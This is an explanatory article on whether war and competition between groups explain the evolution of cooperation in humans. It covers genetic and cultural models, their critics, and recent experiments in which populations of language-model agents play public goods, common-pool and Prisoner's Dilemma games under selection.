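Bowles based the frequency of contests on evidence about war. Violence accounted for an average of 13% of deaths at archaeological sites and 15% in studies of living foragers, compared with less than 1% of male deaths in Europe and the United States in the twentieth century. Among a small sample of foraging groups, territory gained or lost in war averaged 16% per generation. He estimated that this level of conflict had the same effect as one all-or-nothing contest every five to seven generations, and used seven.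 Temperatures at the time also changed by up to 8 °C in less than two centuries, which could have forced groups onto each other's land.

He also assumed that groups share food. Foragers pool about two-thirds of what they acquire, which reduces the difference in success between cooperators and defectors. If a cooperator gives up 5% of baseline fitness, sharing cuts the loss to 1.7%. Monogamy and limits on powerful individuals could have a similar effect.

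Bowles had no data on how much cooperators improve a group's chance of winning. In his more cautious version, an all-cooperator group wins three contests in four and an all-defector group wins one in four. With contests every seven generations, the all-cooperator group then leaves about 14 percentage points more descendants per generation. His formula gives the largest cost, as a percentage of baseline fitness, at which cooperators still increase:

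| Group | Cost with FST = 0.076 | Cost with FST = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 adults of breeding age, two-thirds shared | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| Very large, two-thirds shared | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Very large, one-third shared | 1.8% | 0.1% |

The 32 adults represent an alliance of five bands of ordinary size. With Bowles's FST, quite costly cooperation can spread in such a group. With the estimate of Langergraber and colleagues, self-interest accounts for almost all of the 2.0% in the table. Each of the 32 shares in the victory they help to win, so cooperating at any cost up to 1.8% benefits the cooperator, even without differences between groups. In larger groups this benefit disappears, and cooperation can spread only if its cost is very small.

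Langergraber and colleagues raised two further objections. First, chimpanzees also kill members of neighbouring groups, probably at similar or higher rates, and their groups differ genetically at least as much as those of human hunter-gatherers. If war among genetically different groups explained human cooperation, chimpanzees should have evolved similar cooperation. Second, sharing food and restraining bullies may also require altruism, in which case the model assumes part of what it is meant to explain. Bowles left this sharing out of a later version of the model, from 2009.

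They did not consider the idea disproved, because a single isolated population that differed greatly from its neighbours might have been enough. Bowles cautioned that his results did not imply that humans have a genetic disposition to altruism, only that war could have helped to produce one if they do. His case depends mainly on an FST value that better data have not supported.

### Fog's simulations of genetic group selection

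Agner Fog's *Simulation of group selection models* (2026) asks the same question without relying on one model. The programs simulate most of the mechanisms that theorists have proposed:

- groups with fewer altruists die out more often
- groups with more altruists send out more migrants or found more new groups
- group members keep outsiders away
- members conform to the majority or punish egoists
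- small groups grow separately and then mix, as in the haystack model
- neighbouring groups fight over territory

Fog varied the parameters in each to find where altruism takes over, where egoism does, and where the two coexist. The conditions for altruism were very restrictive. Eusocial insects, some parasites and a few other species meet them, but humans and most other group-living animals probably never did. The result depends mainly on how many egoists migrate into a group, how much groups differ by chance, and how strongly a group's survival or growth depends on its altruists compared with how much altruism reduces the altruists' own fitness.

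Immigration determines whether altruism lasts in the simulation of social insects. A gene that makes nest members exclude outsiders can spread even if it gives no direct advantage, because it protects its carriers from competing genes. Altruism occasionally appears by mutation and drift, but it lasts only where most nests already exclude outsiders.

The model that Fog considers most realistic for humans and chimpanzees, in *Computer simulation of biological evolution in structured populations*, gives each group a territory. Only altruists fight for it, so a group's strength depends on its size and its share of altruists. Winners take land from weaker neighbours, grow, and split when their territory becomes too large. Each split can leave one new group with more altruists than the other. Losing groups shrink because their land supports fewer people, so whole groups need not die at once. Altruism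 took over in this model only when Fog set the parameters to unrealistic values.

Under Bowles's formula, a drop in FST from 0.076 to 0.005 cuts the cost that cooperators can bear by a factor of 16 in very large groups. By the migration formula of Schonmann and colleagues, an FST of 0.076 corresponds to about six migrants per group per generation and an FST of 0.005 to about a hundred, although recent shared ancestry can also keep groups similar.

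Fog's claim that all quantitative models rule out a role for group selection in human evolution is too strong. Bowles's model allows such a role, and the repeated-activity model of Schonmann and colleagues allows altruism in groups with several migrants per generation. The disagreement is about which parameter values were realistic, and the genetic data of Langergraber and colleagues support Fog on this. He concludes that human altruism must have involved culture, including norms, rewards, punishment, reputation and leadership.

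### Groups that compete through culture

Cultural group selection is competition among groups that differ in norms, beliefs or institutions. These differences can persist even when people move between groups. Khan gives the example of women who marry into another group. Their children inherit half of their genes from their mothers but may grow up speaking only their father's language and holding his group's values. Migrants may also adopt local customs because they copy the majority, because they face punishment if they don't, or because a custom such as a common language is useful only if others share it.

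Groups can compete culturally without anyone dying. A more cooperative society can conquer its rivals, but *Model 11*, a tutorial on simulating cultural group selection, notes that it may also attract more migrants, and that members of a defeated group can join the winners. People may also copy the institutions of a more successful neighbouring society.

Conquest alone spreads customs slowly. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson studied reports of warfare in New Guinea and estimated that between about 2% and 31% of groups disappeared per generation, depending on the region. Most of the defeated people survived and joined other groups. They calculated that at these rates a custom that helped groups would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to replace a rival custom. This might be fast enough to explain the gradual growth of large societies, but not changes that take a few decades.

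The best direct test is a study of herders in Kenya. If groups with different norms compete, their norms should promote cooperation within the competing groups but not far beyond them. Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, questioned 759 people from nine clans of the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana. People were more willing to cooperate with members of another clan or ethnic group if its norms resembled their own. Differences in norms about raiding predicted this willingness best.

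Groups that live further apart also differ more in their norms (correlation 0.93), so distance might explain the result. Handley and Mathew think this unlikely because norms about raiding are the least closely tied to distance (0.63). They propose that distance lets cultures diverge, and that competition between the resulting groups then favours cooperation within each. The data fit this account, but they also fit a simpler one, in which people who cooperate tend to come to share norms. Some critics add that culture often changes gradually across a region, and that dividing such a region into groups makes the groups look more distinct than they are.

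Other critics question whether people conform as much as the theory requires. *Why humans might help strangers* reviews models in which nonconformists do better than conformists, and others in which conformity makes it harder for helping to evolve, because a new helpful custom is rare at first and people who copy the majority will not adopt it. In some of these models, costly helping evolves more easily through genes than through culture. However, punishment or the need to coordinate could keep groups different even without conformity.

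The cultural estimate in the table is also inconclusive. A b/c of 15 is far easier to reach than 200, but it is still high, and the estimate comes from modern countries instead of ancient bands. Cultural group selection is more plausible if institutions also lower the cost of cooperating. If punishing defectors or rewarding cooperators cut the net cost to a fifth, the same FST would require a benefit of only about three times the original cost.

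### Pinker's objections

In his 2012 online essay *The False Allure of Group Selection*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued against both the genetic and the cultural versions of the idea. Akdeniz and van Veelen quote his later conclusion that "group selection has no useful role to play in psychology or social science".

Part of Pinker's argument is about what counts as natural selection. Genes copy themselves with few errors, their mutations are random, and a gene's success is the number of its copies. Groups rarely copy themselves, their new institutions are often deliberate inventions, and people call them successful because they are large, rich or powerful. Pinker concluded that calling the rise of one state over another "group selection" only renames ordinary history.

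Supporters of cultural group selection reply that evolution requires lasting differences between groups that affect which groups grow or spread, but not random mutation or exact copying. The Price equation supports this, since it covers any kind of inheritance and has a separate term for imperfect copying. The theory is also falsifiable, because cultural group selection could not occur if norms did not pass between generations, if neighbouring groups had the same norms, or if norms did not affect success. Pinker's objection is therefore strongest against loose uses of the term that call any successful group the product of selection without checking these conditions.

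Pinker also argued that human psychology does not look like the product of group selection. If it were, people should readily sacrifice themselves for the group, as worker bees do, but armies have relied on conscription, pay, threats and promises. People also cooperate more when others are watching or can punish them. They may help their group because they benefit from its strength, and group selection is not needed to explain this.

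Defenders answer that groups also compete through their systems of pay, punishment and honour. A society that persuades or forces its members to fight may defeat one that does not, even if nobody in either is an altruist. With this reply, defenders can keep cultural group selection, but they largely concede the point about innate self-sacrifice. Fog's explanation of war is close to Pinker's on this point. In a separate model, people support a strong leader in times of danger, and the leader rewards brave fighters and punishes those who stay out of the battle, so fighting no longer depends on altruism.

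### Repeated meetings and group competition together

People help strangers they will never meet again. Two common explanations are that human psychology evolved among people who met repeatedly, and that it evolved through competition between groups. Charles Efferson, Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Ernst Fehr tested both in *Super-Additive Cooperation* (2024), using simulations and an experiment in Papua New Guinea. In the simulations, neither repeated meetings nor group competition reliably produced cooperation by itself.

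Repeated meetings failed to sustain full cooperation because of strategies that Efferson and colleagues call ambiguous reciprocity. Players in their model can cooperate to any degree, as in many real exchanges. An ambiguous reciprocator gives somewhat more than a very stingy partner and somewhat less than a very generous one. Most models of reciprocity leave such strategies out. When the model included them, these strategies spread and undermined full cooperation.

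Competition between groups failed because the groups soon became very similar, which left selection little to act on. Even when groups differed, two cooperative groups might face each other, and one had to lose. This is another way the choice of opponents can cancel the advantage of cooperation.

Together, the two processes produced much more cooperation than the sum of their separate effects, hence the term "super-additive." Ambiguous reciprocators spread less easily because groups full of them lost to groups of more cooperative reciprocators. The strategies that evolved typically rewarded cooperation from members of one's own group and responded to outsiders in ways that steadily reduced cooperation.

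People in the Papua New Guinea experiment behaved this way, responding cooperatively to partners from their own group and uncooperatively to partners from another. This is evidence that the processes acted together, because the simulations predicted a different pattern for each process alone. But the experiment measured how people behave now, and norms learned in childhood could produce the same pattern without any genetic change. The experiment therefore does not show whether the pattern comes from genes, culture or both.

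### Institutions for shared resources

*Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* applies multilevel selection to people who harvest a renewable resource, such as a forest or a fishery. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that communities that manage such resources well tend to share certain rules. The paper's model includes three of these rules, which define who may use the resource, which resource they may use, and how members monitor each other.

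The simulation starts with 500 individuals in ten clusters on a grid of 41 by 41 squares. Each individual either restrains its harvest to a sustainable level or takes as much as it can. It also has a visible group marker, a monitoring rule, and rules about whom to attack and whom to admit to its resource. Individuals grow, fight, move and reproduce, and their offspring inherit these traits with occasional mutations. An individual may also copy the traits of a larger neighbour.

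In one version, each square had its own supply of the resource and neighbours could share. Some areas collapsed early, and by step 100 the population's total mass had fallen to about 40% of its peak. The survivors were mostly restrained harvesters who had kept others out, and they slowly spread into the empty land. The population lasted at least 1,000 steps in 98% of runs.

According to the two-level Price equation, restraint spread mainly through selection between groups. During the first half of these runs, selection between groups favoured restraint in 96% of the intervals, while selection among individuals favoured it in only 12%. Selection between groups also favoured shared access for members in 87% of the intervals, monitoring in 94%, and defending the territory only against people with a different marker in 82%. These rules worked together. Without monitoring, for example, shared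 access let unrestrained individuals live off their neighbours' restraint.

The result shows that, under one set of parameter values, such institutions can spread without anyone planning them, but it does not show how real communities developed theirs. Because the between-group term also counts traits that help only their bearers, the percentages do not measure how much group members helped one another.

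In the other version, everyone drew on one common supply, and the population died out in every run, after 123 steps on average. Selection between groups acted against restraint in 71% of the intervals, and selection among individuals did so in 78%. A restrained group alone bore the loss from its restraint, while every other group could use the resource it saved.

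## Group competition among language-model agents

Researchers have begun to run similar experiments on agents driven by large language models, AI systems such as Claude, Gemini and GPT that generate text and computer code. These agents have no genes, so what spreads may instead be a strategy, an agent's written instructions (its prompt), or users' choice of model. In most of these experiments, groups only determine who shares benefits with whom. They do not split, die or replace each other.

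### Groups of 4 and groups of 64

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who each send an AI agent to play games for them. Each user chooses a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and an attitude, either Collective or Selfish. The models wrote the strategies in advance as computer programs, in response to prompts that asked for, for example, a "prosocial" or "opportunistic" strategy.

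In each generation, the agents play in random groups of 4 or 64. Each user then looks at one other user, chosen at random from the whole population, and is more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if that user earned more. Selection therefore acts on the combination of model and attitude. There are three games, and in every round an agent either cooperates or defects:

- In the public goods game, each cooperator contributes 1 unit, which doubles, and the whole group shares the result equally.
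- In the common-pool game, members harvest a stock that grows back, and defectors take twice as much as cooperators. If everyone cooperates, each gets 2 units in every round. If everyone defects, each gets 4 in the first round and nothing afterwards.
- In the collective-risk game, every member gets 2 units if at least half the group contributes. Those who do not contribute keep 1 unit more.

The table shows the population after 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs. Welfare is 0% at the lowest possible average payoff and 100% at the highest.

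| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |

Selfish users dominated all three games in groups of 64. In groups of 4, Collective users remained common in two of the games. Willis and colleagues think this is "likely due to group selection". Small groups more often consist entirely of Collective agents, and such groups can earn much more than other groups.

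This explanation is incomplete, because random groups that last a single generation do not help unconditional cooperators. In the public goods game, a defector earns 1 unit per round more than a cooperator in the same group, whatever the group's size. After counting the contributor's own share, contributing lowers their payoff by 0.5 units in groups of 4 and 0.97 in groups of 64, so unconditional cooperators should lose at both sizes. In the donation game, the gap between defectors and cooperators is wider in small groups.

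Many of the strategies are conditional, however. Suppose cooperators contribute in the first round and continue only if every other member contributed in the previous round. Over 20 rounds, each member of a group of four such cooperators earns 40 units, while everyone in a group with a constant defector earns about 20. Conditional cooperators do better than constant defectors once they make up 30% of the population in groups of 4, but only above 95% in groups of 64. The real Collective strategies are often more forgiving than this, and the Selfish ones sometimes cooperate, so these thresholds are only illustrative. They suggest that small groups favored cooperation by making reciprocity easier.

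In the common-pool game, defectors in small groups also reduce their own future harvests by shrinking the stock. An agent that always defects while everyone else always cooperates collects about 79 units over 20 rounds in a group of 64, compared with 40 if it cooperates too. In a group of 4, it collects only about 46.

The collective-risk game differs because a group does best when exactly half its members contribute. These are the payoffs per round in a group of 4:

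| Cooperators | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | – | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0 | – | 1 | 1.00 |

An all-cooperator group earns less than a mixed one, so selection between groups does little to favor it. If one member defects, that member gains 1 unit and nobody else loses anything. The Collective strategies contributed too often in this game, so Selfish ones spread easily. Groups of 4 still did better than groups of 64, in which too few agents contributed to reach the threshold. The 23% in groups of 64 is about what universal defection would give on this scale.

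Willis and colleagues did not run a neutral control, in which users copy each other regardless of payoffs. But the population starts evenly divided and mutations are equally likely in both directions, so the average share of Collective users without selection should be 50%. Selection therefore reduced the share to 40% in the public goods game, even in groups of 4. In the common-pool game, it raised the share only slightly, to 56%.

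The strength of selection also mattered. When Willis and colleagues made users four times as sensitive to payoffs, the share of Collective users in groups of 4 fell to 18% in the public goods game and 12% in the common-pool game. Yet welfare in the common-pool game rose to 94%, because 87% of users now had Gemini's Selfish strategies, which are restrained enough in small groups to keep welfare high. That result depended on one model's version of a selfish strategy. In groups of 64, Gemini's strategies reached only half the possible welfare even when every agent was Collective.

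### When everyone sits at one table

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied selection among models in a different collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If they contribute less than 120 in total, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p. An equal share of the 120 is 20 units, or 2 per round. The players were copies of five models (Qwen3-235B, Grok 4.20, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5), and they played 3,950 games in all.

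All players at a table face the same catastrophe, so whoever contributes less always has the higher expected payoff. If the group reaches the target, a player who gave 2 units less than another keeps 2 units more. If it misses, the expected difference is 2(1 − p).

Huynh and colleagues measured payoffs at tables that mixed two models, then calculated which model would spread if agents imitated those who earned more. Selection changes only which model agents use, while each model's behaviour stays the same. When the whole population was one table of six, selection favoured Qwen, which contributed the least relative to its tablemates. Qwen usually contributed its share for nine rounds and nothing in the last, so its groups often missed the target by a single contribution. At p = 0.9, groups reached the target in 47% of games under selection, compared with 76% in the neutral baseline, where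 models were chosen at random.

When the population had at least seven or eight agents, seated at random tables of six, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk (p = 0.5 and 0.9). Gemini almost always contributed exactly its share. Population size matters here for the same reason that the donation game's payoff gap has the extra term b/(n − 1). At a single table, everyone who benefits from a contribution is also a rival, but in a larger population agents also compete with players at other tables.

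Suppose one Qwen agent joins a population of Gemini agents at p = 0.9, and its table always fails because Qwen skips the last payment. Qwen ends with 22 units and its tablemates with 20, but each of them has only a one-in-ten chance of keeping those units. Gemini agents at other tables are certain to keep their 20.

| Agents in the population | Qwen's expected payoff | Gemini's average expected payoff |
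|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 2.2 | 16.9 |

The damage was less certain in the real games, where groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent still reached the target in 11 of 30 games.

The result depends heavily on the models and the prompt. At low risk, selection favoured Qwen in both small and large populations. The winners also changed when selection was weak or when Huynh and colleagues removed one of the candidate models. Qwen's rate of skipping the last payment varied widely with the wording of the prompt, but the selection analysis used only one wording.

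The successful models also didn't respond much to the stakes. Four of the five contributed about an equal share at every positive level of risk, and four contributed even when there was no risk and contributing only lost them money. Selection that favours such a model spreads a fixed habit of contributing that happens to suit the game at high risk.

### Repeated meetings and rival teams

Efferson and colleagues found that, in people, repeated meetings and group competition together produced more cooperation than either alone. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) looked for the same effect in two teams of three agents playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They used three small models (Qwen3 14b, Phi4 reasoning and Cogito 14b) and ran each condition five times per model.

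In the condition with repeated meetings only, everyone played everyone else and aimed for the highest personal score. Under team competition only, agents played just the other team's members and aimed for the highest team score. The combined condition included matches within and between teams, and agents pursued both goals. These were the average rates of cooperation:

| Model | Repeated meetings | Team competition | Both |
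|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi4 | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito | 50% | 59% | 55% |

In the first round against an unidentified opponent, Qwen3 and Phi4 also cooperated most often when both processes were present, 39% and 43% of the time. Cogito cooperated most under team competition alone. Tonini and Galke suspect that Cogito understood the game less well, since it did worse on questions about the rules and the opponent's behaviour.

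The experiment shows that instructions and tournament design change how these models play, but it does not test group selection. No agent inherited anything and no team replaced another, so there was no selection to compare with a neutral control. The combined condition was the only one in which agents with a team goal met their teammates. Cooperating with a teammate raises the team's score, and most of the increase came from matches within teams. Even an unidentified opponent was a teammate two times in five. No condition had neither process, so the results cannot show whether the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects.

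### Evolution in pairs

In May 2026, Zúñiga Bolívar used newer models to rerun the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma test that Willis, Du and colleagues introduced in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025). GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies under three styles of prompt. The three attitudes then competed in a Moran process with 12 agents, 500 times per condition. Each run ended when one attitude had taken over. Selection acts on the attitudes, and the strategies do not change.

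Without selection, an attitude's chance of taking over equals its starting share, so no separate neutral simulation is necessary. When the three attitudes began with four agents each, aggressive strategies would take over 33% of the time by chance. With the standard prompt, they did so in 2% of runs for three of the models and 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When eight of the 12 agents began as aggressive, the neutral chance was 67%. Aggressive strategies then took over in between 12% of runs, for Claude with the standard prompt, and 65%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt that described the game as a real-world situation.

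Random errors made aggression more successful. When 10% of moves were switched to their opposite, populations with an aggressive majority ended up entirely aggressive in 52% to 77% of runs. Asking models to criticise and rewrite their own strategies also raised the payoffs of aggressive strategies relative to cooperative ones. The company that made a model was a better predictor of the outcome than the model's generation, but each company's model also turned its own strategies into code, which may explain part of the difference between companies.

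Groups do not compete in this experiment, and its cooperation comes from direct reciprocity over 1,000-round matches. GPT-5.4 Mini was among the models whose aggressive strategies did worst here, yet its Selfish strategies made up 65% of the population in the public goods game with groups of 64. The two studies use different games and prompts, so Zúñiga Bolívar leaves the reason open. A likely cause is that an agent in a pair can stop helping a partner who defected, while an agent in a larger group sees only how many others cooperated and can withhold help only from everyone.

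Networks may also keep reciprocators together. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma while their prompts mutated and spread for 100 generations. Cooperation persisted on every type of network, but its stability depended heavily on the network's structure and the language of the prompts (English, French or Hindi).

### Selection or rewriting

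When a language model rewrites prompts each generation, the rewriting itself may push the prompts in one direction. An early example is a 2024 donor-game study by Vallinder and Hughes. In each of ten generations, the better-performing half of the agents survived and passed advice to new agents. Cooperation rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5 and fell with GPT-4o. All three models are now old, and the study could not separate the effect of selection from a bias in how the models wrote new strategies.

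*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how large such a bias might be. Its 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds, and mutated copies of successful agents' prompts replaced those of bankrupt agents. When the market penalised wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In a neutral control, where agents died and reproduced at random, accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. The rise in the control was not statistically significant with only ten runs, but without the control, all of the gain in the market would have looked like the result of selection.

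Fewer studies have examined selection among whole groups of agents. Huynh and colleagues report that in *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (2026), by Luis Celiktemel and colleagues, prompts collapsed into defection under individual selection but stayed prosocial under group selection. Agents might also consider group success when deciding whom to copy. In *When groups attract* (2026), models from six families preferred an imitation rule that used both group and individual information over rules that used only one. This was a stated preference, and the users in the simulations with groups of 4 and 64 compared only individual payoffs.
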